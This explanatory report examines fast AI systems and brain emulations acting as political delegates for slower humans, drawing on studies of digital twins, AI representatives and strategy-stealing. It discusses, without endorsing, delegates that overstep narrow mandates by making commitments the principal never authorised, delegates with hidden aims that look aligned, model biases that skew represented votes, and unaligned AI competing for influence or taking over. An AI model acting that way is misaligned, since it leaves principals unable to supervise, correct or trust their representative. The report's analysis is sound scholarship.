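# Fast AI and uploaded delegates as political representatives of slower humans

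## How large is the speed gap, and what would a delegate do about it?

Digital minds are minds that run on computer hardware. They include AI systems and whole brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains and so far exist only as a research goal. Many people who write about the long-run future of AI expect digital minds to think much faster than humans one day. If digital minds also come to do much of the work of government, such as drafting laws, negotiating treaties and settling disputes, decisions that bind ordinary people could take only hours or minutes. People would keep the right to vote and to complain, but most of their complaints would come after the decisions had been made.

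One proposed answer is for each person, or humanity as a whole, to be represented by a *delegate*, an AI system or uploaded mind that runs at digital speed and acts politically on their behalf. The person or group it acts for is the *principal*. People have long sent lawyers, ambassadors and members of parliament to places where they could not be themselves, but the difference in speed between delegate and principal would be new.

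### Why a digital mind could be fast

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that computer clocks tick millions of times more often than human neurons fire, and that signals can move faster through a machine than along a nerve. They conclude that, given enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think "at least thousands of times (and perhaps millions)" faster than people.

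A mind's speed depends on more than its chip's clock rate, though. Simulating one millisecond of a neuron's activity takes many clock cycles, and the parts of a large computer have to wait for one another's results. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues identify memory and the links between processors, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain. A mind's speed also depends partly on who pays for it, because running faster takes more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect that at low speeds, doubling the speed takes about twice the hardware, and that each further increase costs more as speeds approach the limits of technology.

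Figures for the speed gap differ by several orders of magnitude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), imagines an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom says it could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though a one-metre fall takes just under half a second, or about an hour and a quarter at that speed. At a million times, he imagines the emulation doing a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The economist Robin Hanson, in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), puts the typical speed in an economy of emulations at 1,000 times human speed.

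Figures for AI systems in the nearer future are smaller. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. But later in the essay he describes AI systems operating hundreds of times faster than humans, and then a country of them taking ten cognitive actions for every human one. In the scenario *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of an AI researcher run at about 50 times human thinking speed by September 2027.

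### Two clocks

The speed-up factor, *s*, is the number of years of its own time that a fast mind lives through in one calendar year. Its *subjective time* is calendar time multiplied by *s*.

For an emulation, the speed factor *s* has a clear meaning, because the same computation finishes sooner. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that running a computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. The arithmetic below does not depend on that claim. An AI delegate may have no experiences at all, and what matters in politics is how much thinking, drafting and haggling it can do in a day. For an AI that is not a copy of a brain, *s* is less precise. *AI 2027* compares the model's output with human thought, which it assumes runs at ten words a second, but a system that drafts 50 times faster than a person gains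 nothing from that speed while it waits for a reply.

| Calendar time | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night (8 hours) | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| One week | 1.9 years | 19 years | 192 years |
| A four-year electoral term | 400 years | 4,000 years | 40,000 years |

All these speeds are assumptions, and politics need not speed up in full proportion to them. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed do the thinking of 15 million people, but progress in algorithms speeds up only about fifty-fold because experiments have to wait for computing power. Politics also has slow steps, since somebody has to build the power line, and the humans who live under a law need time to learn of it and obey. Nineteen subjective years in a week might hold nineteen years of argument and only a few months of events. If events did keep pace, the outlook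 for humans would be grim. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened at their historical frequency on digital timescales, one human lifespan would have to include an implausibly large number of them. At *s* = 1,000, an eighty-year life covers 80,000 subjective years, so even one upheaval a century would mean 800 of them.

### One night

Suppose a regional council runs the electricity grid, and its decisions bind the human households on the network. Most of its members are digital minds at *s* = 1,000. At 23:00, as one householder goes to bed, a member proposes a rule about which homes lose power first when supply runs short. The council allows 60 subjective days for comments, 120 for bargaining, 30 to settle the text and vote, and 90 for appeals, a schedule that would look unhurried in a human parliament. Comments close at 00:26, bargaining ends at 03:19,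 the vote comes at about 04:00, and appeals close at 06:12. Every member has followed the procedure, and when the householder wakes at 07:00, the rule is that homes with heat pumps, including hers, lose power first.

What she could have had on her side during those 300 days depends on the powers she gave away before she fell asleep.

An adviser can only watch, analyse and inform. If it lets her sleep, it has most of a year to write a briefing, but the rule will already be in force when she reads it. The human researchers in *AI 2027* are in much the same position with a far smaller speed gap. They wake each morning to another week's worth of progress, and when they suggest an idea, the AIs often give them a report showing that it was tested three weeks ago. The adviser could wake her instead. If she needs twenty minutes to come round, read a summary and decide, two weeks pass in the council,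 and a four-month negotiation can absorb that delay once or twice. At *s* = 10,000, the same twenty minutes would take up 139 days, which is longer than the whole bargaining phase. Even when awake, she would depend on her adviser, because she would be choosing among options that it had picked out and described. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a world in which people who still act in complicated domains rely on AI systems both to understand what is going on and to get strategic advice, though he does not think this is bad in itself (Christiano, 2023).

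The second arrangement is a delegate with a narrow *mandate*, which sets out what she has authorised and asked it to do, including what it must refer back to her. Hers might let the delegate file comments and appeals in her name, and accept any rule that leaves her home without power for no more than ten hours a winter. Engineers already work on permissions of this kind for AI agents, on a much smaller scale. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user named Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the authority expires automatically. The framework in *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds conditions, such as limiting the authority to the EU. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes such cases in general terms, with the principal transferring a "bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act" and keeping the authority that the mandate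 records.

By ten past eleven the householder's delegate has spent a week of its own time on its objection and filed it. At about two o'clock a bloc of members offers to move homes with heat pumps down the queue if those households will back a separate measure on water charges. Her mandate does not mention water, so the delegate can either wake her or decline and let the bloc make the deal with someone else. Bargains across unrelated subjects are ordinary politics, and a negotiator who may speak on only one subject has little to offer. The mandate's time limits may also be looser than she thinks, because at *s* = 1,000 an authority that lapses after a calendar week lasts 19 years for the delegate.

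A delegate with full powers takes the water deal. It may also join the bloc, trade support across several later rules and promise her backing for years ahead. She probably wakes to a better place in the queue, but also to commitments on subjects she has never considered, made to parties she has never heard of. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks to AI agents, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat autonomy as a matter of degree, from following specific instructions to pursuing sub-goals freely, without checks or permissions. They write that the most autonomous agents would have to be trusted with moral decisions, and they doubt that people will ever choose to permit that. They also want tighter limits on authority wherever an action is hard to undo. Speed makes a delegate's promises harder to undo, because a promise made at two o'clock is, by seven,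 about seven months old for everyone who has been relying on it. If she disowns it then, she is breaking a settled agreement.

The powers that would protect her best are the ones she can least supervise. If the delegate only advises her, she still makes the decision, but too late for it to matter much. A narrow mandate lets it protect her as long as the night goes roughly as she expected. Full powers let it act for her all night, but then nearly everything depends on what it is trying to do.

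### What she is trusting

The property she needs in an AI delegate is usually called *intent alignment*. Christiano defined it in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that an AI is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. The definition concerns the delegate's motives, so an aligned delegate can still be wrong about what she wants. For example, it might get her off the front of the queue through a swap that puts the elderly couple next door there instead, not knowing that she is fond of them and would never have agreed. It could also understand her perfectly and then lose the vote. Conversely, a delegate with aims of its own might bring home an excellent rule because the rule happened to serve those aims too, and from home she could not tell that delegate from an aligned one.

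Intent alignment gives some protection against ignorance, because a delegate trying to do what its principal wants will also try to find out what that is. It will weigh how much a question matters to her against the disruption of waking her and the two weeks of bargaining time that her answer would take. It may misjudge this trade-off too. When the principal is a nation or all of humanity, what the principal wants is harder to determine, because the members want different things and some procedure has to combine them.

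The alternative to an aligned AI is an *uploaded representative*: a running emulation of a human brain, either the principal's own or that of someone the principal trusts. The right motives would come with the brain, so nobody would have to build them from scratch. That holds only for a real emulation. Following a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom drew in 2008, Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none. This difference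 matters for a political delegate, which spends much of its time on questions that no diary covers, so a chatbot built from someone's letters and posts belongs with the AI delegates.

Human emulation is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues report models of the worm *C. elegans* that reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain that reproduce the known dynamics of some circuits. No one has yet recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The current method of mapping a brain's wiring works only on dead tissue, which researchers fix, slice and image. A living principal who wanted her own copy as a delegate would need a non-destructive method, or would have to appoint someone else's emulation.

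With either kind of delegate, the householder would have three concerns. The first is whether she would keep her influence. A delegate does her little good if everyone else's is better, although Christiano has argued that people with equally capable AI on their side could roughly keep the share of influence they started with. The second is whether the delegate would stay faithful over time. At *s* = 1,000, ten calendar years of service are ten thousand years for the delegate, far longer than any human institution has kept to its founders' purposes. Even if she reviewed the delegate monthly, about eighty years of its own time would pass between reviews. The third is whether she would still have a part in politics. Even if every review went well, she might wonder whether she was taking part or only being well looked after.

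## How well can an AI stand in for a particular person?

A delegate can be faithful to a person's stated instructions, their present preferences, or their *preferences on reflection*, which are what they would want after more information and thought. The householder told her delegate to accept any rule that leaves her without power for no more than ten hours a winter. But if it had woken her at two o'clock, she would have refused any deal that harmed the couple next door, though she never wrote that down. And if she had spent a week reading about how grids fail, she might have concluded that homes like hers should lose power first. Her delegate could vote differently on the same rule depending on which of these it followed.

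Political theorists have long argued about whether representatives should follow voters' opinions or their own judgement. In November 1774 Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol, who had just sent him to Parliament, that a member owed them his judgement as well as his industry, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He objected especially to binding instructions, because Parliament decided after a debate that voters three hundred miles away had not heard. A *trustee*, in Burke's sense, acts on their own judgement of the principal's interests, while a *mirror* reproduces the principal's stated views. (Political theorists usually call the mirror a "delegate", a narrower use of the word than in this report.) *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats this dispute as a design choice for AI representatives, and connects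 it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of "extrapolated volition", in which an AI would follow the preferences people would have on reflection rather than their immediate ones.

Burke's point about distance applies with more force to a sleeping principal. By morning she has missed 300 days of debate, and she has no view on the water deal for a delegate to mirror. The closest human model is probably what the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, in *Rethinking Representation* (2003), called "gyroscopic" representation. Voters choose someone whose character and convictions they already approve of, and that person then acts on those convictions with little thought of reward or punishment from them. Such a representative needs no instructions and hardly needs to report back. But this depends almost entirely on voters judging the representative's character correctly at the start, and people have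 had far more practice judging each other than judging AI systems. Even an AI delegate with the right character on its first day might not keep it over centuries.

### The outcome she would have got

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a representative is good if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one the person's own participation would have produced. This definition does not require access to anyone's thoughts.

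In their formal version, the participants have a profile of behaviours π\* and interact with a decision mechanism τ, such as a voting rule or a mediator, until they reach an outcome ω. Putting a model in the place of one or more participants gives a new profile π̃. One could demand that the model say exactly what the person would have said at every point. Jarrett and colleagues think this is too strong, because much of what people say makes no difference to the decision, and also too weak, because small mistakes in single replies can compound over several rounds. They compare expected payoffs instead:

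distance(π\*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π\*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ )

Here Q gives each participant's payoff from the outcome, and L measures the gap between the two sets of payoffs. The distance is the widest gap across the mechanisms and payoff functions considered, so a perfect representative has a distance of zero. Jarrett and colleagues prove that exact copies always have a distance of zero, and that other behaviours do too when some part of what people say has no effect on payoffs. A good representative can therefore be terser or ruder than its principal, as long as this doesn't change the payoffs.

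The definition becomes awkward when the council runs a thousand times faster than the householder. "Her own participation" would have to mean sitting through 300 days of argument at the council's speed, which would probably change her mind about several things. The outcome test then sets a standard close to her preferences on reflection, which is more ambitious than it was meant to be.

Jarrett and colleagues used data from an earlier British study, in which groups of three to five people looked for common ground on divisive political questions. Each participant wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each participant wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The data covered 1,662 of these discussions, with 2,290 people. Jarrett and colleagues trained language models of two sizes to write a participant's critique from the question, the participant's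 opinion, the draft and, in some versions, further information about the person. They then tested the models on 330 discussions and 462 people left out of the training.

When untrained models wrote the critiques, the final statements were clearly worse for the participants. When trained models wrote the critiques, the statements were little or no worse, even with models replacing every member of the group. One participant had written that some wealth tax should be mandatory but that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger trained model's critique agreed with the draft and warned against a tax so severe that people left the country. The smaller trained model's critique only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance.

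The result is encouraging, but the task was fairly easy. The mediator always had each person's own opinion, and the model only had to react to a draft in line with that opinion, which it could read. The payoffs came from another language model that estimated how much each participant would agree with the statement, and no participant judged the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that they mean their representatives for simulations, not as substitutes for human accountability.

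They also had a larger language model compare each new statement with the one that the humans' own critiques had produced. On this measure, when a model replaced one participant, training that model made little difference, although the estimated payoffs fell when it was untrained. Jarrett and colleagues attributed the small difference to the mediator, which tended to disregard outlying critiques. A test of outcomes can detect bad representation only if the mechanism responds to individuals. In an election with a million voters, one vote almost never changes the result, so a delegate that voted at random would nearly always pass. Judging a delegate by its worst case over many mechanisms guards against this in theory, but the experiment used only one mechanism.

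### Tests against people's own answers

A more direct test is to ask a person some questions, have a model answer them as that person, and compare. Researchers call such a model a *digital twin*. Joon Sung Park and colleagues used interviews to build twins of 1,052 people. Because people do not always answer the same question the same way, the researchers asked each person the questions again two weeks later and divided the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. A score of 1 means the twin predicted the person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers did.

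*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, when given only the interview, and 0.86 when also given survey answers. A model given only the person's demographics scored 0.74, so demographics alone provided most of the twins' accuracy, and a full interview added 0.09. The twins did worst on economic games, scoring 0.66. These games are the part of the test closest to a delegate's work because they involve choices about money rather than opinions.

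*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a larger data set by Toubia and colleagues, with more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Twins based on it had an average accuracy of 71.7%, which was about 87.7% of people's own consistency. This implies that people's own consistency was about 82%.

Wang and colleagues doubted that accuracy of this kind shows that a twin captures much about its own person. They pointed out that if a set of twins gives the right average, shuffling their answers at random among the people would not change that average. If 60 of 100 households favour a rule and 60 of their delegates vote for it, but the yes votes fall on households at random, only about 52 households would have a delegate that voted as they wished (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The researchers tested twins on reconstructions of 12 behavioural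 studies and on an added study of how partisans think the other side sees them, where knowing a person's party should help with prediction. The twins could reproduce the average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and fuller information about each person helped on some measures, but did not reliably make twins a better substitute for asking people.

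How much this matters depends on what the delegates are doing. In a straight vote on the rule, the shuffled delegates would produce the correct result, so by Jarrett and colleagues' outcome test nobody would have lost anything. But much of politics is about deciding who bears a burden. When the council decides which homes go to the front of the queue, a delegate that can predict what the average household wants, but not what the one it represents wants, will bargain for the average household.

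Other tests had similar results. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models can fill in a personality questionnaire as a given person would. In many set-ups the models' answers stayed close to what they would have guessed about anyone, so the paper concludes that low average error is not evidence that a model can predict an individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only a partial one. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites research in which models predicted majority groups better than minorities and tended to caricature the groups, though models with more personal information showed less bias.

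Some evidence from Brazil points the other way. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from volunteers who chose between pairs of proposals during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. After training on some of the choices, six language models tended to predict the rest more accurately than a rule that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. So the models did pick up views that cut across party lines. But the party rule is a weak benchmark, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

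### When the delegate judges for her

All these tests concern the mirror, because its predictions can be checked against the person's actual answers. For a trustee, there is usually no answer to check against. Fulay and colleagues instead studied how a model's votes change when it estimates what would be good for a person rather than predicting what that person would choose.

They had GPT-4o invent a hundred Americans with detailed biographies, and asked four models how each of them would vote on a set of policies. The mirror simply predicted the vote. The trustee gave scores from 0 to 100 for how well the person would fare after a yes and after a no, in each of six five-year periods, and added them up with a discount factor α between 0 and 1:

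U(yes) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

It did the same for "no" and voted for the higher total. With α near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the next five years, and with a small α it hardly counts. A simpler version had only one short-term and one long-term score. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of the policies, without asking it to represent a voter, and they call this opinion the model's default.

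Ten of the policies were contested, such as raising immigration or lengthening prison terms for violent crime. On these, the votes of trustees that gave weight to the long term moved towards the model's own default. The figures below are the share of votes that matched that default.

| Contested policies | Mirror | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
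| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Averaged over the four models, 59% of the population was in favour of increasing immigration under the mirrors and 92% under the trustees. Most of the shift came from Republican and poorer profiles, because the models' defaults leaned liberal and the mirrors of Democratic voters were already close to them. One exception to the pattern was the minimum wage, where Claude Sonnet's trustees were slightly further from its default than its mirrors were.

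Experts largely agree on the other five policies, which included fluoride in drinking water and the safety of genetically modified food, and on these the trustees moved towards the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for instance, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as the benefit of a trustee, to be weighed against the bias on contested questions. But the models' defaults already agreed with the experts on all five policies, so a trustee that had only moved towards its default would have produced the same numbers. The study could not separate good judgement from bias because it included no policy on which the model's default differed from the expert view.

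The voters were also invented, so nobody knows how they would really have voted, and even the mirrors' figures are guesses. The study does show fairly well that a model draws on its own general views when it has to work out someone's interests, since a biography gives little indication of how a person would fare under higher immigration in 25 years' time. A delegate that aimed at preferences on reflection would have the same problem. Researchers could partly test such a delegate by letting people study an issue for a week and then checking whether it had predicted the views they reached, but none of these studies did so.

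### Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents already deliberate on behalf of real people. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges its memory good enough, and writes a short opinion in the user's name. Agents can also propose consensus statements, and every agent ranks the proposals to determine a winner. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. They can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and it interviews them about that topic before taking part. When Low and colleagues wrote their report in May, the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

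The researchers could not directly measure whether an opinion was what the user would have written, so they measured how similar the opinions were to one another. They used cosine similarity, which compares the numbers a language model uses to encode two texts and gets closer to 1 as the texts get more alike. Within the same deliberation, opinions that agents wrote from memory had a mean similarity of 0.745 (766 opinions), while those written after a topic interview had a mean of 0.649 (33 opinions). Some users ran their own agents elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, and those agents' opinions had a mean of 0.747 (107 opinions), almost the same as the 0.745 for opinions written from memory.

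High similarity alone proves little, since people who sign up to such a website may simply agree with each other. The gap between 0.745 and 0.649 is more informative because it suggests that asking people about a topic brings out differences that their agents' memories miss. But 33 opinions is a small sample, and people who choose a topic and sit through an interview about it may hold more unusual views than the rest. A language model also wrote the opinions in all these groups, so even a distinctive opinion could misreport what the person thinks.

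Agents with longer memories of their users did not write more distinctive opinions, as would be expected if they drew on those memories. Instead, memory length had a weak positive correlation (+0.15) with similarity to other opinions. Low and colleagues suggest that the opinions reflect the model's own prior on a topic rather than what the agent knows about its user. They add that users with long profiles may be a narrower group to begin with.

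In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions in one deliberation began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues note that all but one of the agents had a substantial memory of their user, but they counted 200 characters, or about two sentences, as substantial, so some agents may have had little to go on. The site also instructed agents to state the user's position as a clear claim in the first sentence, which encourages such openings. The repeated wording is good evidence that one writing habit shaped 36 people's opinions, but weaker evidence that those people would have disagreed with what came next.

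Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. Low and colleagues conclude that correction works when people use it, and that the site should make it easier to use. Most users may have been content with what their agents wrote, or they may never have read it, and the figure doesn't show which.

Low and colleagues had only 12 exchanges in which users explained their corrections, about half of them after an email that asked users to review opinions with a high risk of misrepresentation. These explanations are more informative than the number of corrections. Several users toned down claims that were too strong, and one changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a second consideration to the one their agent had committed them to, and one complained that they could not understand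 the text at all. The agents' instructions probably caused some of these problems. To prevent bland summaries of both sides, they barred agents from using "however" or any hedging phrase, so a user with a mixed view would get a firmer opinion than they held.

### What people tell their delegates

A long interview on every topic would fix some of this, but people have limited time for interviews. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, built a mathematical model of how much people would choose to tell a delegate. Two people each have a preferred position θ on a line, and the AI begins with a prior μ, its guess about people in general. Each person reveals a share α of what there is to know, between 0 and 1, and the delegate then states a position that on average equals

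λ(α)·θ + (1 − λ(α))·μ

where the weight λ rises with α. The group's decision is the average of the two delegates' positions. Each person wants to minimise the squared distance between that decision and their own position, plus a cost of revealing that grows without limit as α approaches 1.

In equilibrium nobody reveals everything, though this follows almost directly from the assumption that complete disclosure costs infinitely much. The more interesting results concern who reveals what. Someone whose views are close to the AI's prior can stay silent and still have a fairly accurate delegate. The further a person is from the prior, the more they have to reveal to get comparable representation. For the simulations, Chen and colleagues use λ(α) = α and a cost of −ln(1 − α). Solving their equations with those functions and a prior of 0 gives these results:

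| Positions of the two people | Share each reveals | Decision through delegates | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 67% and 67% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and −3 | 89% and 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 81% and nothing | 1.2 | 2 |

When two people agree completely, the decision lands a third of the way from their shared position to the AI's prior, because each relies on the other to do some of the explaining. Two people who are opposed each reveal more, to stop the other from pulling the decision away, and get exactly the decision they would have reached in person. In the last row, the person at 1 tells the delegate nothing and still gets a better result than by attending in person, at the expense of the person at 3.

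The model is very simple. Real preferences do not lie on a line, and Chen and colleagues assume the pull towards the prior rather than finding it in data. But the tests of digital twins and the Habermolt opinions suggest that the assumption is about right. If it is, people with unusual views would have to put in more effort with their delegates and would still be served less well. A group of like-minded people with unusual views would fare worst, because its members have no opponent to make them speak up.

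### Would she notice?

If the householder could tell when her delegate was wrong, she could keep correcting it until it was right. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) studied people helping to build their own delegates for questions about household energy. Twelve people in the UK filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model turned each person's answers into a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, answered some energy questions, compared their agent's answers with their own, and refined the agent where it was wrong. Afterwards, they and their agents separately answered questions on five new scenarios.

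Ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but the answers that people and agents gave separately matched much less consistently. Some agents leaned the same way as their person on every scenario, and at least one leaned differently on nearly all of them. The agents' answers were consistently more alike than the humans' and more often "strongly" for or against, and no agent chose "neither", although some people did. When an agent and its person leaned opposite ways on a proposal to slow down electric car charging when there was little renewable power, the agent was always in favour and the person against. The people worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents cited the benefits to the grid. One participant objected to another proposal because, without fail-safes, a sick child might not be able to keep warm. That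 person's agent supported the proposal but asked for safeguards.

Fell suggests several reasons for the gap between trust and accuracy. The interview ended once the agent had given good answers, so people left having mostly seen it succeed. People tend to accept flattering general descriptions as personal ones, and to like things they helped to make. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, which raises agreement without making the agent more accurate about what they had thought before. People who see only one agent also can't tell that all the agents lean the same way.

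Fell acknowledges that, with twelve participants, this is a case study. He also had no comparison group of people given ready-made agents, so he cannot show that helping to build the agent caused the trust. The study does show that a person's satisfaction with a delegate can be a poor guide to its accuracy, at least on subjects where they have no settled views. Fell points out that people's later answers are not a firm standard either if their views on an unfamiliar subject are still forming. Most of what comes before a regional electricity council would be unfamiliar to the people it affects.

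### The error on the first day

When a twin can draw on hundreds of a person's own answers, its error on survey-like questions is moderate, about ten points more than the person's own inconsistency. As a crude guide, suppose that ten points mean one decision in ten, and that the householder's delegate takes one decision on each of the council's 300 days. In a single night it would then decide about thirty matters differently from her, in addition to any differences caused by her own inconsistency. Its error would probably be larger in bargaining, judging by the economic games. Its error on a question she has never thought about can't be measured, because she has no answer to compare with.

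The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose that households oppose a rule by 55 to 45. If one delegate in ten votes the wrong way at random, the margin shrinks to 54 against 46 and the rule still fails. If instead ten delegates in every hundred wrongly vote yes because the model they run on is biased towards the rule, it passes by 55 to 45. Most of these studies found this kind of bias, with delegates leaning towards the answers the model would give for anyone. Using a variety of models might cancel out some of the bias, though Habermolt's outside agents were no more varied than its own.

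Better models should reduce the errors that come from weak reasoning, and several of these tests used models that are now well out of date. But better models would still lack information that the householder never told anyone. She could be asked for it during the session, but at *s* = 1,000 an hour's interview takes 42 days of the council's time. She could do the interview before the session starts, but it would cover only the subjects that somebody thought to ask about, which would not have included water charges.

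## Would people with equally capable delegates keep their share of influence?

Suppose engineers have removed most of these errors. The householder's delegate understands her well, tries to do what she wants, and is as fast and clever as any other council member. She could still lose influence to a rival that never has to stop and ask anybody, because a small advantage compounds over thousands of subjective years. The main argument that she would keep her share combines a theorem about games with an assumption about the world.

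### Ninety-nine people and one AI

In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor studies games in which players choose their actions at the same time and then receive nonnegative shares that add up to 1. The shares depend on the players' actions and may also depend on a fact about the world that the players don't know. The games are symmetric, so if two players had swapped actions, they would have swapped shares too.

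Taylor proves a result about coalitions with at least (k − 1)/k of the players in these games, where k is a whole number greater than 1. If such a coalition knows the other coalitions' policies, it has a policy that gives it at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, whatever X turns out to be.

Suppose 99 people with delegates face one unaligned AI, so that k = 100. The AI may choose at random, for example buying land with probability 0.7 and building solar farms with probability 0.3. Each of the 99 delegates then chooses independently with the same probabilities. All 100 players follow the same strategy in a symmetric game, so each can expect 1% of the total, and the people together can expect 99%. If the rival were a group of ten among a thousand players, the majority would split into 99 groups of ten, and each group would copy the rival group's joint lottery.

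The 99 do not have to cooperate with each other. Taylor thinks a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that required a whole majority to keep a secret would be fragile. In her proof, players share secrets only within groups of the rival's size.

A coalition of 60% meets the condition for k = 2 but not for k = 3, so the theorem guarantees it only half of the total. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition just short of two-thirds cannot get more than half. A side that starts with 60% is therefore not guaranteed to keep that share, even if its delegates are as good as its rival's.

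Taylor sees a larger problem in applying the theorem to the real world, where the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances. Copying a rival that drills for oil on its own land doesn't help someone who has no oil. People would have to copy the rival's general way of turning its situation into resources, and Taylor thinks it is not obvious how to extract that from another agent's behaviour.

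Her game also leaves out differences in speed, since everyone moves once, at the same time. If a person sleeps for eight hours while a rival lives through eleven months, the two are not in symmetric positions. In this argument, the delegate is meant to restore the symmetry.

### Influence to use later

Christiano applied the theorem to a world in which humans control 99% of the resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. The hope is that at least 99% of the universe's resources would end up serving things that humans like. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he names the premise behind this hope: for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power they can decide how to use later.

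The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. Christiano explained in the comments that he imagines the aligned AI using the same procedure for finding good plans that the unaligned AI used, rather than watching its rival and copying it. If that works, it removes much of the difficulty of learning a rival's policy.

Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Humans can build the same factories as an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, and decide later what to use them for. This is very attractive for slow principals. If the householder wants a year to think about what kind of future she would like, her delegate, running at *s* = 1,000, can spend its thousand years accumulating assets and then let her choose. Christiano describes one natural strategy as getting into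 a good position to influence the world and then asking the user.

Christiano's case is strongest for money. An aligned AI can invest exactly as an unaligned one does, except that the profits go into a different bank account. Other strategies are harder to copy. Someone who gains influence by working with people who share her values can be imitated only by people whose values are at least as common, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the other way round. Another exception is a parliament with obscure rules, where some manoeuvres favour one set of values and have no counterpart for the others. Christiano suggests that a group might still protect itself by keeping the option of setting up a different parliament, but he is unsure of this. He calls the strategy-stealing assumption a plausible default and says there is no clean argument for it.

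This exception covers most of the householder's problem. The council's vote produces a rule about her heating, which she cannot save and use later. Her delegate can make some of her influence flexible, for example by backing a bloc tonight in return for its support on a subject she will name in the spring. But a promise of unspecified support is worth less than a specific promise, and a member that already knows what it wants can bargain for a specific one.

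Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, raised a further worry about deciding later. Some highly consequential decisions may need to come early, measured by how much computation has been done rather than by clock time. If so, a fast delegate uses up the available time while its principal sleeps. Lukas Finnveden, who had bargaining with distant civilisations in mind, replied that only thinking relevant to the bargain should count, so designing better cooling systems, for instance, would do no harm. His reply would reassure someone whose delegate does engineering more than it would reassure the householder, because a political delegate mostly bargains.

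### A representative for everyone

Writers on AI have discussed the strategy mainly as a remedy for gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thought, voting, consumer choice and less formal kinds of control lose their force. For example, a state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax and do little work. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

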